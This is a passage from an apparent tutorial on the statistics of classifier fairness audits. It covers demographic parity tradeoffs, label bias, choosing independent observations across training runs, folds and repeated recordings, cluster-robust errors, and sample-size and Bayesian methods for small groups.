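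If the two groups taking the screening test are the same size, 82% of people who test positive overall are sick, as are 9.5% of those who test negative. Using these two rates as the scores gives a mean squared error of 0.099. The group with the higher base rate contains 80% of the sick people and 40% of the healthy ones, a difference of 0.4, so the right-hand side is about 0.04. The test has the same error rates in both groups, so imbalance is zero and miscalibration has to account for the whole amount. A positive result is correct for 90% of the people who get one in the high-rate group but only 61% in the other. A negative result is wrong for 17% of the people who get one in the high-rate group and 3% in the other.

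A developer could adjust the scores to remove the miscalibration, but imbalance would replace it. The total shrinks only if the scores become more accurate or the groups become more alike. In Elzayn and Goldin's experiments on the COMPAS data, the total fell as they gave their models more information. Standard methods for improving fairness tended to reduce one kind of inequality and increase another, and the total rose when accuracy fell.

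The identity doesn't include Δ, so closing an accuracy gap doesn't remove the other inequalities. The identity's terms can also cancel. In the example with opposite errors, the base rates are equal and the right-hand side is zero, but a positive result is correct 75% of the time in group 1 and 87.5% in group 2. The resulting miscalibration exactly offsets the imbalance in error rates. Elzayn and Goldin stress that such offsets are arithmetic and that the identity doesn't make them ethically acceptable.

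### The cost of demographic parity

Demographic parity also limits accuracy. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proves that under demographic parity, the two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference between their base rates. At least one group therefore has an error rate of half that difference or more.

If 40% of a group is truly positive and a classifier labels 25% of it positive, the classifier must be wrong about at least 15% of the group. In general, a group's error rate is at least the distance between its base rate and its rate of positive predictions. Under demographic parity, both groups have the same rate of positive predictions. The distances from that rate to the two base rates add up to at least the distance between the base rates, so the two groups' error rates do too.

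With base rates of 10% and 40%, the error rates of a classifier that satisfies demographic parity must therefore add up to at least 30 points. The screening test's error rates are 7.5% and 15%, which add up to only 22.5 points, so it can't satisfy demographic parity. It gives positive results to 11.5% of one group and 31% of the other. Someone who knew every true outcome could satisfy demographic parity by labelling 25% of each group positive. Both ΔDP and Δ would then be zero, but 15% of the labels in each group would be wrong. In a later version of the paper, Zhao and Gordon (2022) show how to build a classifier that reaches the limit, given the best possible predictor.

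Their 2019 experiment used census records in which 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earned at least $50,000. They trained a model to predict income while penalizing it for internal patterns that revealed a person's sex. At the strongest penalty, ΔDP fell from 18.9 points to 2.8 and the overall error rate rose from 15.7% to 20.1%, but the accuracy gap fell only from 11.5 points to 11.2. This kind of training helps with accuracy parity only if the best prediction rules for the two groups are similar and the outcomes are not too noisy.

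### When the labels are wrong

All of these calculations treat the recorded outcomes as true. If the labels are wrong more often for one group, an accuracy gap can appear where none exists. Suppose the classifier is really right for 90% of both groups and all of group A's labels are correct, but 8.75% of group B's labels are wrong for reasons unrelated to the classifier's mistakes. The classifier agrees with a label when both are right or both are wrong:

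0.90 × 0.9125 + 0.10 × 0.0875 = 0.83

The auditor would find the 7-point gap from the running example, and a larger sample would only make it more convincing.

A gap can also stay hidden if the classifier has learned the mistakes in the labels. Petersen and colleagues cite a commercial program that used patients' past health care costs as a stand-in for how much care they needed. Access to care differed by race, so the program's risk scores were racially biased. Checking the scores against costs would not have revealed the bias.

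*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) measured the effect in models that mark out regions of an image. The researchers deliberately corrupted labels and scored the models against both the corrupted and the clean labels. In one data set, raising the level of corruption from 50% to 75% shrank the measured gap between groups from 11.4 points to 10.0, while the true gap grew from 5.5 points to 17.0.

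Labels can also change the result of a significance test. Juni, Feragen and Parikh (2026), in *False Confidence*, studied a model that outlines the bones and discs of the neck on 76 MRI scans. They scored the same outlines twice, first against experts' outlines and then against those of a second model trained on some of the same expert examples. Switching to the second model's outlines raised the average overlap score from 0.897 to 0.973, because the two models shared many mistakes. The largest gap between age groups fell from 2.7 points to 0.6, but the number of significant results rose from 0 of 63 tests to 11, all for age. The spread of scores within each group had fallen to about a quarter of what it was, so the tests could detect a much smaller gap.

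In criminal justice, researchers want to predict who will commit another crime, but they can observe only who gets arrested again. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, asked what would happen to the COMPAS results if white people who reoffend are less likely to be arrested. They assumed that 12% of the white defendants had reoffended without being caught, which would make the true reoffending rates equal for black and white defendants. Some researchers had expected the differences in error rates to shrink if the base rates were equal. Instead, for most of the ways in which COMPAS could have classified these hidden reoffenders, the differences were larger than the measured ones. (For simplicity, the calculation assumes that there were no false arrests and that the records for black defendants were complete.)

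An auditor can use the same approach without knowing which labels are wrong, by asking how many errors it would take to explain the result. In the running example, it would take errors in 8.75% of group B's labels, and someone who knows how the labels were made can judge whether that is plausible. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) found demographic parity the most robust to several kinds of measurement bias, and measures of prediction reliability the most fragile. In the experiments of *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), changing positive labels to negative in the disadvantaged group's training data harmed fairness more than leaving out members of that group.

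### Harm does not depend on the cause

A wrong result harms the person who gets it, even if a high base rate explains why their group gets more wrong results. People who take the screening test don't know whether they are sick. Someone in the high-rate group has a 15% chance of a wrong result, twice the chance in the other group. It doesn't help them to learn that the test has the same error rates in both groups among sick people and among healthy people.

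Some medical researchers use the word "bias" for any accuracy gap between groups. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* defines bias as a difference in performance for or against a group, and notes that a patient the algorithm wrongly labels healthy may go untreated. Petersen and colleagues explain how gaps can arise without any fault in the model, but still say developers must address them for care to be equitable.

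The difficulty of a task also depends partly on people's choices, such as using frontal X-rays and not measuring hormones. A company that blames an accuracy gap on hard cases should explain why it did not collect the information that would make them easier.

Juni and colleagues, by contrast, attribute the age gap in their own results to age-related wear, which makes older spines harder to outline, and conclude that it is not unfairness. But they also rely on the gap being too small to matter clinically. If it had been 20 points, older patients would have had good reason to complain, whatever the cause.

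This is a good argument for reporting every gap, with or without an explanation, but it does not show that a developer should close the gap by any available means. In Zhao and Gordon's experiment, the model made more mistakes overall and the accuracy gap barely moved. The cause of a gap matters most when choosing a remedy, because collecting more data, collecting better measurements and correcting labels solve different problems.

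### Balanced accuracy and error rates

Balanced accuracy is the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate, so it doesn't depend on the base rate. The table compares it with ordinary accuracy in the examples so far. Each pair of rates lists the group with the lower base rate (group 1 or group A) first.

| Example | Accuracy gap | Balanced accuracy gap | True positive rates | True negative rates |
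|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening test | 7.5 points | 0 | 70%, 70% | 95%, 95% |
| Opposite errors | 0 | 0 | 90%, 70% | 70%, 90% |
| Running example, version 1 | 7 points | 0 | 70%, 71% | 95%, 94% |
| Running example, version 2 | 7 points | 11.9 points | 70%, 50% | 95%, 91% |

Balanced accuracy distinguishes the two versions of the running example, which Δ cannot do. But it averages the two rates, so the opposite errors cancel out and show up only in the separate rates. It also gives the positive and negative classes equal weight, however rare one of them is. If 1% of a group is positive, that 1% determines half of the group's balanced accuracy.

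The choice between accuracy and balanced accuracy can change how large a fairness method's side effect appears. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, tested a method that sets a separate cut-off for each group to equalize error rates. It lowered accuracy by 13.3 points, both in the whole population and in the worst-off subgroup. Balanced accuracy fell by only 5.7 and 3.2 points, respectively. Part of the larger loss arose because ordinary accuracy rewards a classifier for matching the base rate.

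Equal error rates don't guarantee that predictions are equally reliable for both groups. In the parole table, the true positive rate, true negative rate, accuracy and balanced accuracy are all 60% for both sexes, but a prediction of success is less reliable for the men. An auditor shouldn't expect all of these measures to be equal. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) recounts earlier work showing that when base rates differ, any two of demographic parity, equal error rates and calibration are incompatible.

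The separate rates are also less certain than Δ, because each uses only some of the cases. In version 2 of the running example, the 50% true positive rate for group B is based on 20 people, and its 95% Wilson interval is 30% to 70%. The confusion matrix for each group is therefore the most useful thing to publish alongside Δ. Readers can use its four counts to calculate the base rate, every rate in the table and the uncertainty in each.

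## What counts as an independent observation

The four counts in a confusion matrix give the right uncertainty only if the cases are independent, meaning that the result for one case doesn't help predict the result for another in the same group. That is a fair assumption if group B's 100 cases are 100 people chosen at random, but not if they are five recordings each of 20 people. The same problem arises when a developer trains five versions of a classifier and tests them all on the same people. In both situations there are more results than people, so a formula that divides by the number of results gives a standard error that is too small.

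Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, distinguishes a finished classifier from the learning algorithm that produces classifiers. A program inside a medical instrument that sorts blood cells is a finished classifier, while the part of an email program that relearns what counts as junk from each user's messages is a learning algorithm. To judge either one, an auditor needs to know how the results would vary with new test cases. For a learning algorithm, the auditor also needs to know how much the classifier would change with different training data or different random choices during training.

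Published audits use at least four kinds of observation, and the choice determines what a small p-value means.

| Observation | What varies | What a significant gap suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Who takes the test | This classifier would show a gap on new people |
| Image or recording | Which picture or clip, often of the same person | This classifier would show a gap on new recordings of the same people |
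| Cross-validation fold | Who takes the test and, slightly, the training data | This recipe would show a gap on similar data |
| Training run | The random choices in training, and sometimes the training data | This recipe would show a gap again on the same people |

### Five runs on the same people

Training a neural network starts from random numbers, so two rounds of training on the same data give slightly different models. A seed is a number that fixes these random choices, and researchers often train with several seeds and average the results. Suppose a developer does this with five seeds in the running example and tests all five models on the same 1,100 people. The average gap is 7 points, and the standard deviation between the models is 0.5 points. If the developer treats the five gaps as the sample, then

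- standard error = 0.005 / √5 ≈ 0.0022
- t = 0.07 / 0.0022 ≈ 31

The p-value is about 0.000006 and the 95% confidence interval is 6.4 to 7.6 points. Welch's interval for one model, with people as the observations, was −0.7 to 14.7 points.

The narrow interval correctly shows that the gap would again be about 7 points if the developer retrained the model and tested it on the same 1,100 people, but few people would ask about that. Group B's 100 people may have included more hard cases than usual, and all five models were tested on those same cases. The models' gaps are so similar that the models probably make nearly the same mistakes, so averaging the gaps leaves the standard error from sampling people at about 3.9 points. With 100 seeds, t would be 140 and the gap would look even more certain, but the developer would still have tested only 100 people from group B.

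In *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage*, Shakir, Al-Imareen and colleagues (2026) trained a model five times with different random seeds to recognize four kinds of skin lesion. On test images from the same sources as the training data, the model averaged 3.93 points higher accuracy for female patients than for male ones. A paired t-test on the five per-seed differences gave p = 0.0019. The exact Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses only the direction of the differences and the order of their sizes, gave p = 0.0625.

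That is the lowest p-value the Wilcoxon test can give with five pairs. If there were no real gap, each difference would be equally likely to favour either sex, so all five would point the same way with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 1/16. Even a 50-point gap in every run would not have reached the 0.05 threshold. The t-test can give a lower p-value because it assumes the differences are normally distributed, an assumption nobody can check with five differences.

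Shakir and colleagues treated both tests as sensitivity analysis and warned that their intervals describe variation between model runs, not between patients. In this comparison the two kinds of variation are partly mixed, because each seed also drew a new test set from the same pool of images. An average test set had 508 images of female patients and 609 of male patients. The gap measured on a single set of that size has a standard error of about 2.1 points even if every image shows a different lesion, so one run would not have been enough to tell whether the gap is real. Averaging over five partly different test sets gives a more precise estimate, but the overlap between them makes it hard to know how much more precise.

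### A hundred random splits

Researchers with little data often split it at random into training and test sets, train and test a model, and repeat with a new split. Straw and Wu (2022), in *Investigating for bias in healthcare algorithms*, did this 100 times with the records of 583 Indian patients, 142 of them women, to study four types of model that predict liver disease. Each time they trained on 70% of the records and tested on the other 30%. They used paired t-tests to compare the 100 accuracies for men with the 100 for women.

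In the first experiment, all four accuracy gaps were reported as significant. The random forest was 2.96 points more accurate for men, and the other three model types were 2.7 to 3.0 points more accurate for women. But even if every patient counts as one independent observation, 441 men and 142 women give a standard error of about 4 points for each gap, which is larger than any of the four gaps.

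The false negative rates are a different story. The random forest missed disease in women 21 points more often than in men, and logistic regression did so 24 points more often. There were 92 women and 324 men with liver disease, so the standard error can't be much more than 6 points, and these gaps are at least three and a half times as large. Straw and Wu's main conclusion, that the models miss more disease in women, therefore holds up much better than their accuracy results, although their test gave tiny p-values for both. (In some experiments they also balanced the data by generating synthetic patients from real ones, which took it from 583 records to 1,190. Synthetic patients can help in training, but they add no information about how the model treats real people.)

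In 1998, Dietterich warned against this kind of test, which he called the most popular one in machine learning. He simulated two learning algorithms with equal error rates and counted how often each of five tests found a difference. The t-test over random splits gave so many false positives that he advised researchers never to use it. The splits share most of their training cases and many of their test cases, so 100 splits contain far less information than 100 independent data sets.

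(He also advised against the ordinary test for two proportions, but the reason doesn't apply to accuracy gaps between groups. He was comparing two algorithms on the same test cases, so their error rates weren't independent. Group A and group B are different people.)

Nadeau and Bengio (2003), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, proposed a correction. An ordinary t-test over J splits multiplies the variance of the results by 1/J to get the squared standard error. The corrected version multiplies it by

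1/J + (number of test cases / number of training cases)

The second term doesn't shrink as the number of splits grows, so adding splits can't make the p-value arbitrarily small. With 100 splits of 70% and 30%, the factor is 0.01 + 0.43 = 0.44 instead of 0.01, which makes the standard error 6.6 times as large. A p-value of 0.01 over 100 splits corresponds to a t of about 2.6, which the correction reduces to 0.4. Nadeau and Bengio designed the correction for comparing algorithms, so it is only a rough guide for gaps between groups, but for Straw and Wu's accuracy results it leads to the same conclusion as counting patients.

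*Sex-Based Performance Disparities in Machine Learning Algorithms for Cardiac Disease Prediction* (Straw, Rees and Nachev, 2024) used a similar design with 299 heart-failure patients. It compared the 100 results for each sex with independent t-tests, or with a rank test when the results weren't normally distributed. The models missed a significantly larger share of deaths among women than among men in 13 of 16 experiments, by 3.4 to 17.8 percentage points. But only 34 women and 62 men in the data died. If a model misses between a quarter and a half of deaths, the standard error of the gap is 9 to 11 points, so even the largest gap is less than two standard errors from zero. The 13 experiments also aren't independent confirmations, because they all used the same 96 deaths.

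### Cross-validation folds

Cross-validation reuses data more systematically. In the ten-fold version, the researcher divides the data into ten equal parts, called folds, trains on nine of them, tests on the tenth, and repeats this until each fold has been the test set once. Each person is in exactly one test set, but any two training sets share eight of the ten folds.

Dietterich gives an example of how the results of different folds can depend on one another. Suppose the data contain a small cluster of unusual cases, and the researcher uses two folds. If the whole cluster lands in one fold, the model trained on the other fold gets those cases wrong because it has never seen any like them, and the model trained with the cluster may wrongly apply its label to nearby cases. Both results are then poor, whereas both are good if the cluster splits evenly. In his simulations, the t-test over ten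 folds gave somewhat too many false alarms, though far fewer than the t-test over random splits.

Dietterich's alternative, the 5×2 cv test, repeats two-fold cross-validation five times. The two training sets in each repetition have no cases in common. For an accuracy gap, the auditor calculates the gap in both folds of each repetition, uses the two gaps to estimate a variance, and averages the five variances. The test statistic is the gap from the first fold of the first repetition divided by the square root of that average. The auditor compares it with a t-distribution with 5 degrees of freedom. Dietterich used one gap instead of the mean of all ten because the mean was sometimes badly off, which produced very large t-values.

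The choice of the first fold is arbitrary, and Alpaydin (1999) noticed in *Combined 5 X 2 Cv F Test* that the result could change with factors that shouldn't affect it. His version combines the statistics from all the folds, and in simulations it gave fewer false alarms and detected more real differences. Both tests were designed to compare algorithms. Each model trains on only half the data, which could widen a gap if the smaller group is already short of training cases.

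*Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms* (Joshi, 2025) applies the fold method to accuracy gaps. Joshi trained four types of model to predict whether people released from prison would reoffend, using what the paper describes as 250,000 observations in 250 folds. Joshi then used a two-sample t-test to compare the 250 accuracies for white people with the 250 for Black people. All four models were more accurate for white people, by 0.7 to 1.6 points, with t-values from 14 to 30 and p-values that round to zero.

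These t-values are too large. When folds don't overlap, averaging the fold accuracies is almost the same as pooling all the people, so the test should give roughly the same t as an ordinary test on the whole data set. With 250,000 people in two equal groups, the standard error would be about 0.18 points and the t-values would be between 4 and 9. Unequal groups would make them smaller. Standard errors as small as those implied by Joshi's results would require nearly three million people, so the calculation probably counted the same people more than once. The gaps could still be real, but the evidence for them is much weaker than it appears in the table.

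Runs are a reasonable unit when the question is about the recipe. In *Mitigating Sex Bias in Audio Data-driven COPD and COVID-19 Breathing Pattern Detection*, Pfeifer, Vhaduri and Dietz (2024) tested whether a separate cut-off for each sex would reduce the demographic parity difference of a model that tells two lung diseases apart from breathing sounds. They measured the difference 30 times before the change and 30 times after. It fell from 4.85 points to 0.90, and Welch's test gave t = 4.81 with 30.8 degrees of freedom and p = 0.00004. Welch's test suits this comparison because the results varied far more before the change than after.

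The effect of the change is less clear. Before it, the average rates of positive predictions were 67.6% for women and 69.2% for men, only 1.5 points apart. The average absolute difference was 4.85 points, so women must have had the higher rate in a good share of the repeats. Much of the improvement therefore came from reducing random swings between repeats, not from removing a steady bias against one sex. The result also applies only to the patients in the data, and there were fewer patients than recordings.

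### Several recordings of the same person

Pfeifer and colleagues had recordings from 29 patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, 8 of them women. They cut 14 seconds of each recording into seven two-second pieces, which gave them 203 cases. If the model mistakes one piece of a patient's breathing for COVID-19, it will probably mistake the next piece too.

Statisticians call such groups of related cases clusters. They measure the similarity within a cluster by the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is 0 if cases from the same person are no more alike than cases from different people, and 1 if the classifier is always right or always wrong about everything from one person. With m cases per person, the variance of the group's accuracy is larger than the usual formula gives by a factor called the design effect:

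design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Suppose that group B's 100 cases in the running example are five recordings each of 20 speakers, and that ρ is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so the 100 recordings are worth about 33 independent ones. If ρ were 1, they would be worth 20, the number of speakers. If group A's cases are still 1,000 different people, the standard error of the gap becomes

√(0.90 × 0.10 / 1,000 + 3 × 0.83 × 0.17 / 100) ≈ 0.066

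The gap is now about 1.1 standard errors from zero, down from 1.8. The rough 95% interval, which was −0.6 to 14.6 points, widens to about −5.9 to 19.9 points. With the same ρ, the 56 pieces of audio from Pfeifer and colleagues' 8 female lung-disease patients would be equivalent to 14 independent ones.

Uneven clusters raise the design effect further. If one speaker supplied 62 of the 100 recordings and the other 19 supplied two each, the design effect would be about 20, and the sample would carry about as much information as five independent recordings. (For uneven clusters, m in the formula becomes the sum of the squared cluster sizes divided by the number of observations.) Readers can't see this clustering if an audit reports only the number of images or recordings. Shakir and colleagues report both images and cases. Their 510 smartphone images of female patients came from 313 cases, which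 is fairly mild clustering.

A formula that ignores clusters can overstate the standard error of the gap when the two groups share clusters. For example, if both groups include patients from the same hospitals, a hospital with poor cameras lowers the accuracy of both, and part of that effect cancels when the auditor subtracts one accuracy from the other. The design effect above applies when each cluster belongs to only one group, as a speaker usually does.

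### Standard errors that allow for clusters

An auditor doesn't need to know ρ. Cluster-robust standard errors estimate the effect of clustering from the data by adding up each person's differences from the group average before squaring. In group B, a wrong answer is 0.83 below the average. If the classifier gets all five recordings of one speaker wrong, the ordinary formula squares each difference and then adds them, giving 5 × 0.83² ≈ 3.4, while the cluster-robust formula adds them first and then squares the total, giving (5 × 0.83)² ≈ 17.2. If the classifier had got some of the five right, the differences would have partly cancelled. The auditor adds the squared totals for all the speakers in the group and divides by the square of the group's number of recordings to get the variance of its accuracy. Most statistical software will do this as part of a regression of correctness on group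 membership, where the coefficient is Δ (up to its sign).

The method works well with many clusters but tends to understate uncertainty with a few dozen or fewer. With 20 speakers, it is simpler to calculate one accuracy per speaker and run Welch's test on those accuracies, so that each speaker counts as one observation. This gives every speaker equal weight however many recordings they made, which can change the gap if speakers with many recordings are easier or harder to classify.

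The cluster bootstrap works like the ordinary bootstrap, except that the auditor draws speakers instead of recordings. In each round, the auditor draws 20 speakers from group B with replacement and keeps all of each speaker's recordings. Drawing individual recordings would again treat a speaker's five recordings as if they came from five speakers. Like the ordinary bootstrap, the cluster bootstrap works poorly when a small group has no errors.

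In a permutation test, the auditor should likewise shuffle the group labels between speakers, not between recordings, so that all of one person's recordings get the same label.

### When training runs matter too

Counting people correctly doesn't make the variation between training runs unimportant, and it can be the larger of the two. Shakir and colleagues tested their five models on the same 1,376 smartphone photographs. Average accuracy was 66.0%, with a standard deviation of 3.9 points between models. For a single model, the standard error from sampling 1,376 independent images would be only about 1.3 points. Two teams that followed the same recipe could therefore publish noticeably different accuracies for the same photographs, and an audit of one model wouldn't reveal this. (Each seed also changed which source images the model trained on, so this is more than the effect of random starting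 numbers.)

*Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2023) measures this variation by resampling the training data many times, training a model on each sample, and calculating how often two of the models agree about the same person. The paper calls this self-consistency. A value of 1 means that all the models agree, and about 0.5 means that they split evenly. With 101 random forests trained on the COMPAS data, about half of the people in the test set had a self-consistency below 0.7, which is roughly the value when 82 models predict one outcome and 19 predict the other. For nearly a quarter of the people, the models split almost evenly, so the prediction depended on which model the developer happened to train.

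Group error rates varied too. For logistic regression on the same data, the difference in false positive rate between white and non-white defendants averaged 2.1 points across ten splits of the data, with a standard deviation of 1.8. Cooper and colleagues conclude that comparing a handful of models, as most fairness experiments do, is unreliable. When they combined many models and made no prediction where the models disagreed too much, the groups' error rates were close to equal on almost every benchmark they tried.

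Part of that result comes from declining to predict. With random forests on COMPAS, the simpler method would leave out almost half of the people. On a census data set, about 40% of predictions for the people it left out would have been wrong, compared with 17% for a typical single model. The equal error rates apply only to the people who remain, and someone still has to decide about the others. The census data were also one of two exceptions to the general finding. The gap in false negative rate between men and women there averaged 6.3 points across models, with a standard deviation of only 0.3, so the recipe and data produced it consistently.

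A loan applicant is assessed by one trained model. If that model really is 7 points less accurate for group B, the gap affects applicants in that group even if other training runs would have produced a fairer model. For a model already in use, the main result should therefore be the gap and the uncertainty that comes from testing on a limited sample of people. Variation between training runs matters when a researcher claims that a method reduces bias, or when a company plans to retrain. If a company replaces its model every month, an audit in March may not describe the model it uses in April.

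An auditor with several models trained by the same recipe can account for variation between people and between training runs by resampling both people and models in one bootstrap. In each round, the auditor draws people with replacement, picks one model at random, and calculates its accuracy gap on those people. The resulting interval estimates the gap that another training run might show on new people, although five models are too few to show the full range of gaps the recipe can produce.

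## How many people each group needs

The audit in the running example tested only 100 people from group B, and the tests gave different results on whether the 7-point gap was significant. An auditor can calculate beforehand how many people each group needs. The calculation depends on three choices: the smallest gap worth detecting, the threshold for significance, and the power, which is the probability that the test detects a gap of that size when it exists. Researchers usually choose a threshold of 0.05 and a power of 80%.

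### The sample-size formula

At the 0.05 threshold, a gap is significant if the auditor measures it at more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Suppose the true gap is exactly 1.96 standard errors. About half of all audits would measure a smaller gap and miss it, so the power is only 50%. To reach 80%, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, because 80% of a normal curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. The true gap therefore has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. If each group has n people, solving for n gives

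n = 2.80² × (p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)) / Δ²

where p_A and p_B are the two accuracies. For accuracies of 90% and 83%,

n = 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.1411) / 0.07² ≈ 371

So the auditor needs 371 people from each group, or 742 in all. Because the gap is squared in the formula, smaller gaps require many more people. Detecting a gap half as large, 90% against 86.5%, takes about 1,325 people per group.

When the groups differ in size, each variance has its own divisor, and the sizes have to satisfy

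0.09 / n_A + 0.1411 / n_B = (0.07 / 2.80)² ≈ 0.000624

With 1,000 people in group A, group B needs about 265. Even if group A were infinitely large, group B would still need about 226. An auditor with fewer people than that from group B can't make up for it by testing more people from group A.

These are counts of independent people. If group B's data were five recordings per speaker, with the intraclass correlation of 0.5 from the earlier example, the group would need about 800 recordings from 160 speakers instead of 265 independent people.

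### The smaller group sets the limit

If the true gap is 7 points, an audit of 1,000 people from group A and 100 from group B has a power of about 44% with Welch's test, so it would miss the gap more often than not. The chi-square test has a power of about 56% because it is more sensitive when the smaller group has the lower accuracy.

The minimum detectable gap is more useful than power for interpreting a finished audit. It is the smallest true gap that an audit of a given size has an 80% chance of detecting. For the running example it is 2.80 × 0.0387, or about 11 points. This calculation uses the variance of a group with 83% accuracy, but a group with a gap that large would have lower accuracy and more variable results. Allowing for this raises the minimum detectable gap to about 12 points.

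The table gives the minimum detectable gap for other sizes of group B, when the classifier is right for 90% of 1,000 people in group A and less accurate for group B.

| People tested from group B | Minimum detectable gap |
|---|---|
| 25 | 27 points |
| 50 | 18 points |
| 100 | 12 points |
| 200 | 8 points |
| 400 | 6 points |
| 1,000 | 4 points |
| 10,000 | 3 points |

The first two rows are rough because the formula relies on the normal curve. Group A's size starts to matter only near the bottom of the table. With 10,000 people from group B, most of the remaining uncertainty comes from group A, which has only 1,000.

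Showing that a gap is tolerable can take far more people than detecting it. If the true gap is 7 points and the company wants to pass an equivalence test with a margin of 10 points, it has to distinguish 7 points from 10 rather than from zero. That takes about 1,590 people per group for 80% power.

### A tutorial for fairness audits

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, found little guidance on how much data an audit needs and adapted the standard formula to the measures auditors use. Their null hypothesis is that the gap is no larger than some tolerance, which can be zero. The formula divides by the square of the difference between the expected gap and the tolerance. If the expected gap is 7 points, raising the tolerance from 0 to 5 points changes the denominator from 0.07² to 0.02² and increases the sample from 371 to about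 4,535 people per group. This null hypothesis suits an outside auditor who wants to show that a model is unfair. Singh and colleagues suggest that internal auditors might swap the hypotheses so that they can conclude the model is fair.

The tutorial also covers how to divide a fixed budget between two groups. The best split is proportional to the standard deviation of a single result in each group, here √0.09 = 0.30 for group A and √0.1411 ≈ 0.376 for group B. That requires 325 people from A and 407 from B, or 732 in total. Equal groups are nearly as good, requiring 742. Sampling people in proportion to the population wastes money when one group is small.

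Singh and colleagues trained a model to predict which Americans earn more than $50,000. It gave positive predictions to 44% of white people and 35% of Black people in the test data. With the best split between the two groups, detecting a gap of that size takes 855 people in total. Black people made up 7% of the data, and a simple random sample with that share would need more than 3,000 people to detect the same gap.

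Some measures use only part of each group, and they need larger samples. The true positive rate depends only on people who are truly positive, so its variance per person tested is

TPR × (1 − TPR) / base rate

The true negative rate works the same way, with the share of negatives in the denominator. In version 2 of the running example, 20% of each group is positive, and the classifier finds 70% of the positives in group A and 50% in group B. Detecting this 20-point gap takes about 452 people per group, of whom about 90 are positive. Detecting the much smaller gap in accuracy takes 371 people per group, and detecting the gap between true negative rates of 95% and 91% takes about 889.

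In the income example, the total sample sizes for 80% power range from 855 for positive predictions to 846,671 for the reliability of negative predictions:

| Measure | Gap to detect | People needed in total |
|---|---|---|
| Share of positive predictions | 9 points | 855 |
| True positive rate | 11 points | 1,379 |
| Reliability of positive predictions | 6 points | 4,364 |
| True negative rate | 3 points | 6,540 |
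| Reliability of negative predictions | 0.3 points | 846,671 |

The last row shows the problem with taking the expected gap from a previous sample. Singh and colleagues used the gaps in their own test data for illustration, but an auditor doesn't need to detect a gap of 0.3 points just because an earlier sample had one. The smallest gap that would matter to the people affected is a better choice. The auditor also needs a rough estimate of each group's accuracy, which can come from an earlier audit or a small pilot study. Singh and colleagues caution that using a pilot to set the size of the main study can bias the result, and they suggest a way to combine the two sets of estimates that avoids this.

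### When a non-significant result means little

*KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) presents an audit procedure for models that predict medical risks, which the researchers tested until parts of it failed. They used synthetic patients, 12,000 for each of 16 diseases, so they knew which disparities were present. They compared groups on 15 characteristics, such as age, race and insurance, using the equalized-odds difference rather than accuracy. The equalized-odds difference is the larger of the gap in true positive rates and the gap in false positive rates.

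The difference between age groups averaged 0.113 and was not significant for any of the 16 diseases. But the smallest age group had only about 30 positive cases, and the audit could reliably detect only differences of 0.329 or more, nearly three times the measured average. Roy and colleagues conclude that the lack of significance is not evidence that the model treats age groups alike, because the audit "cannot distinguish absence of disparity from absence of resolution".

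The difference between the sexes was 0.034 and was also not significant for any of the diseases. Roy and colleagues had not built a disparity between the sexes into the data, so this reassuring result was probably right. A report that listed only p-values would show the same result for age and sex. Roy and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the number of positive cases in the smallest group and the minimum detectable gap with every result.

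The size of a group can matter more than the size of its gap. Race had a difference of 0.274 and was significant for 11 diseases, while access to food had a difference of 0.185 and was significant for all 16. The smallest racial group had about 9 positive cases and the smaller food-access group had 123. For combinations of race and insurance, some groups were so small that the minimum detectable difference was 1.02. No difference can exceed 1, so even a model that was right about everyone in one group and no one in another might have escaped detection. (Roy and colleagues did not test the combinations for significance, because they had not set a minimum group size for doing so.)

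Their minimum detectable gaps are probably too high for many characteristics. Of the 12 characteristics whose measured gap fell below the minimum, 10 still had significant gaps for at least 11 diseases. One reason may be that the formula treats both groups in a comparison as if each were the size of the smallest group. It also counts only positive cases, although a gap in false positive rates depends on the negative cases, which were more numerous. A measured gap below the minimum is therefore a reason to distrust a non-significant result, but it doesn't justify dismissing a significant one.

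*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) measured the effect of group size in simulated data, where a classifier found 85% of the positive cases in a large reference group and 70% in several smaller ones. With 5 positive cases in a small group, the test detected this 15-point gap in about 9% of runs, not far above the false alarm rate. With 120, it detected the gap in about 95% of runs. The paper recommends calling a gap in a very small group unresolved, and lists collecting more data and merging groups among the possible responses.

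### Bayesian estimates for small groups

Sometimes an auditor can't get more data, because the group is rare or the company won't share more. Statistical methods can still produce more precise estimates from the same data, but each one does so by adding an assumption.

Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, use different tests for large and small groups. Their main measure is the difference between a group's rate of positive predictions and everyone else's, but the method works for any measure based on the confusion matrix. If the group and everyone else each have at least 30 positive and 30 negative predictions, they run a Wald test, which uses the standard error. Otherwise they use Bayesian inference, which starts from a prior, a statement of how plausible each possible value is before anyone sees the data.

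For accuracy, the equivalent counts in the running example are 900 and 100 in group A and 83 and 17 in group B. The 17 is below 30, so the auditor would use the Bayesian version:

1. Start with a flat prior, in which every accuracy from 0% to 100% is equally plausible for each group.
2. Update it with the data. For a flat prior, this amounts to adding one right and one wrong answer to each group, giving 901 and 101 for A and 84 and 18 for B.
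3. Draw many pairs of plausible accuracies from the updated distributions and subtract B's from A's each time.
4. Take the middle 95% of these gaps.

The result is about 0.5 to 15.7 points, almost the same as Newcombe's interval. The method also works for the group of ten people for whom the classifier was always right, giving an interval of roughly −10 to 18 points.

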